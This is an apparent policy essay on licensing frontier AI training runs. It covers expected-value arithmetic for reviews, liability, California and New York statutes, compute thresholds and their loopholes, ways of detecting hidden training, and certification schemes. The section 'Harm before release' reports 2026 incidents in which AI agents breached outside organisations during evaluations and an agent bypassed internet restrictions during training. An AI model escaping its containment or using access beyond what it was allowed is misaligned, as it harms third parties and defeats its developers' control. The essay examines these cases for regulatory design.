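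Because the three numbers are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the answer in proportion:

| Change to the assumptions | Value of review per run |
|---|---|
| None | $150 million |
| Chance of harm is 0.05% | $15 million |
| Chance of harm is 2% | $600 million |
| Harm is $10 billion | $15 million |
| Harm is $1 trillion | $1.5 billion |
| Review catches 5% of cases | $25 million |
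| Review catches 60% of cases | $300 million |

If the review takes 60 days and each day costs the developer and its customers $1 million, the delay costs $60 million. If the decision-maker also wrongly refuses one safe run in 50, and a safe run is worth $2 billion, wrongful refusals cost another $40 million on average. After these costs, the review is worth $50 million a run if the chance of harm is one in 200. It breaks even at about one in 300 and loses $85 million a run at one in 2,000. No one can currently tell whether the chance is one in 200 or one in 2,000, so confident claims that permits pass or fail a cost-benefit test should be treated with suspicion. The uncertainty is also a reason to require permits only where there is particular evidence of danger, because the runs under review would then be more likely to cause harm.

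Delaying a model can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. The postponed model might have found the software flaws that criminals are exploiting, or replaced an older model with weaker safeguards. But the calculation also leaves out the precautions that laboratories take because they know a review is coming. Those precautions could easily matter more than the cases the reviewer catches.

Rivals abroad may not wait either. If there were an even chance that a foreign laboratory would do the same run and cause the same harm anyway, the review would prevent only half as much harm on average. Its value would fall from $150 million to $75 million and, with costs unchanged, it would produce a net loss of $25 million. This is a serious objection, but it depends on the foreign run being just as dangerous and going ahead regardless. If the rival's best route to the model is stealing the weights,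 a review that makes the domestic laboratory secure them first also slows the rival.

The $150 million is the value of review compared with doing nothing, but a developer that faces lawsuits already has some reason to be careful. Suppose a court would count the review as part of due care and make a developer that skipped it pay for the whole disaster. A firm able to pay $100 billion would face an expected bill of $500 million for skipping the review, so it would arrange one itself. Requiring the review would then add little unless the public reviewer knew more. A firm with only $20 billion would face an expected bill of $100 million, so it would refuse to pay $120 million for a review worth $150 million to the public. A firm with $2 billion would face an expected bill of $10 million and would not pay even $11 million.

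Strict liability has less effect on this decision, because the firm would still pay for the disasters the review missed. The review would save the firm with $20 billion only 30% of its expected bill, or $30 million.

Even these figures overstate how well liability would work. A victim normally has to prove that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm, and a review that catches 30% of dangerous runs probably would not have. Unless there was better evidence about the particular run, the developer could skip the review and still win the case. Negligence law is bad at enforcing precautions that usually fail but are still worth the money, and early reviews of training runs are likely to be among them. A legislature could require developers to buy insurance instead, but the insurer would have to price the same unknown risk and would probably cap its cover far below $100 billion.

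### Reasonable care in AI statutes

Legislators in California and New York have tried several versions of the duty of care, but the enforceable ones have mostly disappeared. California's SB 1047 came closest to making this duty central to a frontier-AI law. It would have required developers of powerful models to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million (Fortune, 2024). The state Assembly passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

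SB 1047 would have combined requirements in advance with judgement of developers after the fact. Developers would have had to put safety protocols in place before training began and be able to shut a model down, according to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. But nobody would have had to approve the protocols. The bill's text also prohibited developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, except for use exclusively related to training or reasonable evaluation. A laboratory that tested a dangerous model on its own computers would have owed the duty of care but been exempt from the ban.

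Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, on 29 September 2025. CEB's *2026 Key Statutory Developments* describes it as the most comprehensive AI transparency law in the country. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law omits SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care.

New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way before taking effect. The legislature's original version would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, explains that the amended Act is close to the Californian law. The phrase "due care" still appears in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, but only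 in the legislature's findings, as something safety will partly depend on.

The amended Act requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This gives developers the certainty of a rule, but they write the rule themselves, and a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise as little as possible. The penalties are also tiny compared with a possible loss of $100 billion.

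A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a permit but is in substance notification with a fee, because the statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and people officials can contact, and contains nothing about whether a particular run is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to DWT.

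The New York Act's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This partly addresses the complaint about incumbents, but it conflicts with Shavell's second determinant, a company's ability to pay for the harm it causes. A start-up that has raised enough money to train a frontier model but has hardly any revenue is the company least able to pay for a disaster, yet it has lighter duties under the Act.

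Ordinary negligence law still applies to all of these companies. RAISE does not let private individuals sue over a breach of the Act, but it expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. Someone injured by a model in New York can still argue that the developer was careless, and may use the developer's published framework as evidence of the precautions it knew about.

The longest argument over that kind of lawsuit concerned California's SB 813. Under the March 2025 version, a private body designated by the attorney general could certify a model, which would have given its developer civil immunity for harm the model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), replaced immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so a court would have assumed that the developer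 of a certified model had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise.

The bill that became law on 9 September 2026 contains neither idea (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires a state agency to set criteria for approving independent auditors by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Hand treated industry custom in much the same way in 1932.

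The final version is better for catastrophic risks. Developers may pay these auditors, though the payment may not depend on the result, and immunity would have let a company buy its way out of liability with a favourable report. There is a reasonable case for immunity when fear of lawsuits would stop a very valuable activity. But the same question will arise over any permit for a training run, and a permit that shielded developers from liability would remove their reason to take precautions that the official had not thought of.

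### Harm before release

SB 1047's exception for training and evaluation matters because models can do harm before customers have access to them, as several did in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a cybersecurity evaluation of the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part.

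On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including an internal one, had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

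These incidents show that a model can damage strangers' computers while its developer is still training or testing it. They are weaker evidence that liability is inadequate, because the victims and developers are known and no public account suggests a loss that OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay. On Shavell's determinants, an ordinary lawsuit is a reasonable way to handle damage of this size. But the next escape might involve a more capable model and a target where the damage would be more serious, and lawsuits over small accidents would not ensure that the developer could pay for it.

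RAISE might not have required a report of these incidents even if it had been in force. It treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would have to qualify on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

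Of the three, a training permit would most plausibly have prevented the September incident, because it happened during a training run. An official could have made approval depend on an outside test of the run's isolation from the internet. The testers would still have had to find a weakness that OpenAI had missed, even though the Hugging Face attack two months earlier had given it good reason to look. Requiring the run to stop automatically at the first unauthorised contact might have been more useful, though this would have limited the damage without preventing the contact.

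A permit that covered only the start of training would probably have done nothing to prevent the other two cases, which happened during evaluations. Anthropic's had been misconfigured, and an official could have approved a good plan that staff later set up wrongly. To cover such cases, the permit would need conditions on how the developer tests the model, and someone would have to check that the developer meets them. Requiring a permit might also lead to more of these failures, since an official deciding whether a run is safe would want evidence from the same kind of cybersecurity test that went wrong in July.

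## Which training runs would need permission, and could unauthorised ones be found?

A permit can impose conditions only on a covered run, meaning a training run that meets the legal trigger. Most legislatures that have set such a trigger based it on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is a crude measure of danger, and it has become cruder as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. But developers know roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts, which is when they would have to apply for a permit.

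### Why computation became the trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), above which a legal duty applies. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, in a pattern regular enough that researchers call it "scaling laws". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add practical reasons for using a compute threshold. A developer can estimate the total computation from its plans, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without reading the developer's code. Runs that use more computation also cost more, so small firms mostly stay below the threshold. Evasion is partly self-defeating, because a developer that cuts computation to avoid the law usually gets a weaker model.

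They concluded from this that computation should be a first filter that picks out models for notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine which precautions the law requires. They would accept some precautions based on computation alone, provided that regulators could lift them later. A permit requirement based on computation alone would therefore rely on that measure more than they do.

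### Estimating the size of a run

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute depends on only two numbers, the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token (N) and the number of tokens it trains on (D).

For each token, the computer first makes a prediction, which is called the forward pass. It multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters. Each layer of the network now needs two calculations of about the same size as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on that layer's parameters, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. The backward pass therefore costs about 4N per token, and the total computation C is

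C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

The formula leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing the tokens in a long text with one another.

In Example A, a model with 10^12 active parameters trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold of 10^26.

In Example B, a model with 4.9 × 10^10 active parameters trains on an assumed 3 × 10^13 tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13, or about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25.

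Many large models consist of separate parts and use only a few of them for each token. The formula counts only the active parameters, so Model B could have many times more in total. Model B is also close enough to the threshold that the assumed number of tokens determines which side it falls on. Training it on 4 × 10^13 tokens would have put it over, at about 1.2 × 10^25.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, might do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a training run of about three months would use 40,000 chips for example A and about 3,000 for example B, which would be much easier to hide.

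### Thresholds in law and in bills

None of the main compute thresholds triggers a permit. They trigger duties to notify, test and publish.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government, report security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in total | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
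| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations, including substantial modifications | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly audit | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Retain a licensed outside body for continuous assessment | Bill |

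The American order mostly applied to future models. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), no known model had crossed its threshold of 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, while about 20 had crossed the European threshold. A model that crosses the European threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

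The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office explains that the FRONTIER Act measures revenue and spending over three years and includes a developer's affiliates. The June discussion draft had set its heavier duties at $500 million of annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The new test is better at covering a well-funded start-up that has little to sell, though a laboratory with billions in investment and less than $50 million in revenue would still fall outside the "large" tier. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues note that by 1 December it seemed Trahan might advance her reworked version without him.

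### Where the count goes wrong

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, since the later stages usually added around 1% more computation. That advice quickly became outdated. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its competitors soon adopted the method. By mid-2025 industry observers estimated that the later stages made up 10 to 20% of all training computation and expected the share to grow (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

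Computation is harder to count in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. The model writes many attempts at each task, and every attempt takes about 2N operations per token even if the model learns nothing from it. A statute has to specify whether those operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about text that one model generates to train another, and about failed runs that restart from a saved copy. A developer that finished pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations would cross the American threshold partway through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as many, so it would have to foresee this and apply before the reinforcement learning began.

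A developer could also avoid a threshold by modifying one model repeatedly. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. They proposed counting it when it exceeds 15% of the original computation. If an official applied that test to each round separately, a developer could start at 7 × 10^25 operations, add five rounds of 14% each and reach about 1.2 × 10^26 without any of the rounds counting. Using a cumulative total would prevent this, but even a trivial adjustment to a model already above the threshold would then count as above it too. A permit scheme would therefore need a second threshold for additions. California's vetoed SB 1047 had one for fine-tuning a covered model, set at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

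In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling a deployed model's abilities from the original training run. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assessing such models allow for up to a tenfold reduction in training compute. If model B were a student, its adjusted compute would be as high as 8.8 × 10^25 operations, far above the European threshold but still below the American one. Distillation inside one laboratory is manageable, because a permit for the teacher can set conditions on its students. Regulators have no such permit to rely on when a firm trains its student on answers from a competitor's public service.

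Better algorithms also reduce the computation that a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering equally dangerous models, and it would then cover smaller and poorer firms. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it, for example if models above the threshold turn out to be harmless. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them.

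Developers can also improve a trained model's results by letting it compute for longer on each question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training computation. None of the training-compute regimes reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty tied to the computation used for answers.

Finally, companies can divide a run between them. One could train a model using 6 × 10^25 operations and sell it to a second, which then adds the same amount. Unless the rules count all the training a model has received, whoever owns it, neither company would exceed the threshold. They could also work in parallel, each training a copy on different data and combining the changes at intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over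 the internet and synchronised the copies only every 38 minutes. Such methods make splitting a run much more feasible, though it is unclear how many developers would attempt it.

The amount of computation used is still a good way to identify the largest pre-training runs, which are expensive and hard to shrink without making the model less capable. But it is a poor way to identify modest runs that make an already capable model more dangerous, and reinforcement learning has made such runs more important.

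### Capability, spending and automated research

A law could base the permit requirement on dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. These properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Because developers would apply for a permit before the new model exists, the requirement would have to depend on the previous model's test results. For example, a laboratory whose last model could break into well-defended computers would need permission for further large runs based on it. A developer could avoid the requirement by not testing for dangerous abilities, so the law would work only if another rule made the tests compulsory.

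Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation, where products change quickly but the large firms are easy to identify. A spending trigger also needs revising less often than a technical one, and it covers risks that counting operations would miss, such as a laboratory failing to protect a secret algorithm.

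The argument for basing rules on a company's spending is persuasive for audits and security rules, which apply to the whole company. But spending does not determine which runs need a permit, because a laboratory that spends $1 billion may do thousands of experiments a year. It is more useful for ruling out small firms than for choosing among a large firm's runs.

Automated AI research is the least developed of these triggers. Trahan's reworked bill stops short of requiring permission for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case that shows why such a trigger is hard to write. In it, a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor that falls below the threshold. A law could treat the successor as covered because of its origin, but people and smaller models may also have contributed to the design, and the successor may then help to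 design further models. A trigger based on any use of AI in research would cover nearly everything a modern laboratory does. A better trigger would apply when AI systems choose, run and adopt changes to their successors without a person approving each change, but an official could confirm this only from the laboratory's internal records.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), European, British and American arrangements have all relied on developers' own figures for computation, with no independent technical check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the problem of catching violators into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

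Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are the easiest place to start. A provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the customer's computation. It can therefore rule out a covered run without seeing any code. It can also recognise a run spread across its own data centres fairly easily, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), but a run spread across several providers is much harder to detect unless they share customer data, which raises problems of confidentiality and competition law. Executive Order 14110 relied on providers to identify and report relevant training, but that federal scheme ended with the order. Reporting by providers also does not cover developers that train in their own data centres.

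Customer checks have advanced further, though for a different purpose. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, summed across linked data centres. Suppliers must obtain records of the centre's checks on who owns its customers, and treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

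The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The checks therefore begin well below the size of a covered run. But they identify the customer, reveal little about the computation, and do not apply to American companies training in the United States. The rule may also be vulnerable in court because BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to expand its authority.

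A register of data centres and chips would show where a large run could take place. Parts of one already exist. The BIS rule exempts shipments to American-headquartered companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil from a new licence requirement if exporters report the chips, quantities and users every month. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose chip imports and power use. Public research can fill some of the gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch AI has located facilities holding only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips have no traceable owner.

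Satellites help find large sites missing from a register. A data centre above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One image classifier found every such site in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis, and that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

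These figures support a high threshold. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need over nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP at the assumed rate, but only a month to reach 10^25. With 1,000 chips, reaching 10^26 would take about eight years and reaching 10^25 about nine months. Several hidden sites could combine their work, but each additional site employs people who might reveal the run.

Location checks would reveal whether chips have left the location their owner registered. In one design, a server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The check does not reveal what the chip is computing. In November 2026 lawmakers were considering adding parts of the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Act would require location checks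 on exported chips. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia had announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were.

Researchers have tried to infer what known chips are doing from the electricity they use. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of simulated runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter sits outside the operator's equipment, so inspectors would not have to trust the operator's hardware or staff.

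They then simulated eight ways of hiding. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, concealing up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. The longer observation matters because a 1% false-alarm rate applied every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at every innocent site. In small-scale tests, hiding this way required 93 to 267% more computation to train an equally good model.

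The evidence comes from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has shown that the method works as well at a real one. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect than pre-training, since the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which resembles ordinary use of a model.

Measurements closer to the chip have worked on real hardware, but they require more access. Kimpson and colleagues cite a probe on a chip's power cables that separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. A method that used the chip's own activity counters reached 98.2%, but fell to between 43 and 87% when operators disguised the hardest workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether a chip's supply current matched recordings of the work its operator had declared. The check worked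 when the recordings included every declared workload. When one was missing, the check could flag legitimate work or miss hidden training. The operator also controls the chip on which inspectors make the recordings, so it could slip forbidden training into them.

All of these methods are still at the research stage. Even a perfect method would show only that a site was training something. To establish that the run needed a permit, inspectors would have to add up its computation over months and link the total to a particular model's history.

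### Runs moved abroad

When American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, they could apparently still rent time on the same chips in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An American developer facing a long permit review might also rent chips abroad, so a permit law would have to cover a developer's runs wherever they take place, including those of its subsidiaries. The BIS rule already depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. It also applies when remote access is used to train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a middleman cannot do the training for them.

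None of this lets one country control developers in another. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments first require domestic developers to notify them of training runs, then move towards requiring advance approval for particular runs. An international agency would later check each country's system, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. He concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large data centres.

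Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include official approval before training, but their thresholds vary widely. Two would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and license those above 10^25. The strictest would ban runs above 10^24 and monitor those above 10^22, as well as clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which satellites could not find.

### A list short enough to enforce

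A workable permission requirement would apply only to developers that spend above a set amount, such as $1 billion a year. For those developers, it could cover any run that takes a model's total training compute past 10^26 FLOP, or that adds another 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model already past that threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning and product updates would not need permission. Officials could check most of this from chip numbers, hours of use and financial records.

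That would still leave out the most worrying kind of smaller run. The list should also include substantial reinforcement learning that aims to improve an ability already found dangerous in compulsory tests of the starting model. This would cover the laboratory in the opening example if its existing model were good at attacking computers. The law would have to define "substantial" with a number. Power meters would be little use for enforcing this part, so officials would need training records and people inside the laboratory willing to report violations.

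Developers should at first only have to notify the government of automated research. Requiring a permit would be premature until officials can tell a self-directed research process from engineers using AI tools, and the notifications would help them learn to do so.

Such a list would miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model from a competitor's. Lowering the spending floor and the threshold enough to catch that firm would also require permission for many harmless runs, at sites too small to find reliably.

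## What would a developer have to show to get permission?

Most proposals leave a future regulator to decide what evidence a developer must supply to get a permit. *Certified Safe* (2024) answers this in more detail than the others, with a procedure modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. Each project would go through five phases, and the developer would need approval from an imaginary agency, the Federal AI Administration, to move from one to the next.

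### Before the run

During the first phase, ideation, the laboratory is still deciding what to build. Its engineers discuss the design informally with the agency, including which features they could later prove safe. They only have to file the amount of computation they expect to use. Projects below 10^26 operations normally leave the process at this point, although the agency can keep a project in if it falls slightly below the threshold or uses an untested design.

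For most larger projects, the agency convenes a board of its own officials and independent machine-learning experts. The developer then submits a training application with five parts:

1. A description of the model, its training data and how the developer plans to offer it to users.
2. A timetable that gives the number of operations for pre-training, reinforcement learning and any other stage.
3. Forecasts of how well the model will score on tests at set points in the run, with margins of error and the reasoning behind them. The saved copies that the laboratory tests at these points are called checkpoints.
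4. Safety measures that could cope with abilities somewhat beyond the forecast.
5. Security at every site that will hold the model. The agency could certify data centres in advance, at levels that reflect how powerful an attacker they can resist.

The board concentrates on the forecasts, because they determine how much protection the run needs. If it cannot verify the reasoning behind them, it will probably reject the application. *Certified Safe* expects developers to forecast carefully, since a high forecast commits them to expensive precautions and a low one could get the run paused. This is optimistic, because a low forecast can still save money. If the extra precautions cost $50 million and a low forecast carries a one in five chance of a $200 million pause, the expected cost of forecasting low is only $40 million.

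### During the run and after it

While the model trains, the laboratory tests the checkpoints and compares the scores with its forecasts. If a score falls outside the margin of error, the laboratory must revise its later forecasts and may have to add security. The board can also order a pause, for example if a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is likely to improve much further. It can also order one if the original application would have failed with the revised forecasts.

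Meanwhile, the agency leads in setting the requirements that the finished model must meet, and the laboratory plans a set of tests for each one. In aviation, such requirements can be very exact. A two-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet up, and its emergency lights must last ten minutes after a landing. The FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* does not attempt an equivalent list for AI, and suggests that early versions rely more on broad principles because models are still poorly understood. This is a serious gap, because "safe enough" has no definite meaning without such a list.

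After training, the laboratory runs the tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the laboratory which ones. Because this access comes with the permit, the agency would not need a warrant.

If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model or ask to release it more narrowly. A developer that changes the model must repeat a large sample of the earlier tests. If the application succeeds, the developer receives a certificate listing the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal, even inside the laboratory. The certificate does not need regular renewal, but the developer must keep testing the model, report incidents and admit inspectors.

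The procedure suits a laboratory that trains one model over several months and then sells it. How it would apply to a laboratory that puts the same model through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning is less clear. Each round might need a full application or only a notification, depending on whether officials saw it as a new project or an adjustment. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first version of the scheme might require approval only before release, and add the training permit once models become more attractive to thieves. The escapes of 2026 are another practical reason to require approval before training.

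### Lighter and heavier designs

Anderljung and colleagues sketched a simpler scheme in 2023. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and might also need one to develop it. It would earn the deployment licence by meeting safety standards. The development licence would depend more on the laboratory than on the model, and could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each run. Belfield's phased scheme has the advantage that officials would see many runs before they had to rule on one, because it begins with notification and moves to approval later.

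ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require developers to get a training licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would file a detailed plan for managing risks, including how they would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. Data centres that run above 10^17 operations a second would need a separate compute licence and have to track their hardware and check their customers. A centre running at exactly that speed would take about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so many of the licensed sites would be too small for a run that needs a training licence. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need a third kind of licence, with automatic approval for applications that closely resemble existing ones.

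ControlAI would also ban some abilities whatever the size of the training run, including the ability to improve other AI systems. As printed, one of its rules forbids development "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which is presumably the opposite of what the group meant. ControlAI has since drafted a UK bill that would ban superintelligence and restrict the resources that could contribute to it. Alex Sobel MP introduced the bill in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

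The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) is much weaker. This bipartisan bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to follow testing and security standards during training, but would not have needed permission to train. Before release, a developer would have run an evaluation designed by the office and submitted the results. The office could then have reviewed the model, and only an express prohibition would have blocked its release. The bill does not clearly require the developer to wait for the review to finish, because it leaves timelines to later regulations.

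Its definitions narrow it further. To "deploy" means to give access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a laboratory could have used a prohibited model internally. The office could act only on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, so a model that evaded its developer's control would have counted only if it posed one of them.

*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a summary by Sen. Blackburn's office of her 2026 draft, describes a Department of Energy evaluation programme that developers of advanced AI would have to join, and whose requirements they would have to meet before deploying a system. On a literal reading, this tests cooperation, so a developer that answered every question and submitted to every test could release a model that did badly, unless the programme required a good result. The draft also includes a duty of care and product liability, so it at least follows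 Shavell's advice to combine regulation with lawsuits.

The programme has the same name as the one in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would let the energy secretary demand model weights. Under the bill, evaluation would be a first step. According to Congress.wiki, the secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and the programme would develop options for controlling superintelligence that could include nationalisation.

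### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders–Casar bill is stricter than any of these, but sources disagree on what would need permission. Wilkins and The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describe permits for advanced development, while the Los Angeles Times describes permission only for deployment. Roll Call's more specific *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) probably explains the discrepancy. It reports that the new department's rules would make companies submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

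This leaves open whether the department could reject a plan. If it could, filing a plan would amount to applying for a training permit. Otherwise, filing would only notify the department, and the only permit would come at release. The summary by Sanders and Casar refers to "model review processes" for both development and deployment, which fits either reading.

The distinction would matter only after the pause, because until then developers would have no permit to apply for. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained on more than 10^25 operations, which is also the European threshold. The secretary could set and update the criteria for advanced AI, according to The News International. Since the pause would end only when the department acted, a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by not setting up the department.

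The sponsors narrowed the permanent ban during September. Their first summary defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later version, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems that could disempower humanity.

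The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons, deceiving people or modifying their own functions. Deception is a poor criterion without a much tighter definition, because a model that bluffs well at poker can deceive people. If the department applied the word broadly, it would have to ban ordinary models that it might otherwise license.

People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and The News International reports that they could also be excluded from the industry for ten years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced, permanent dissolution.

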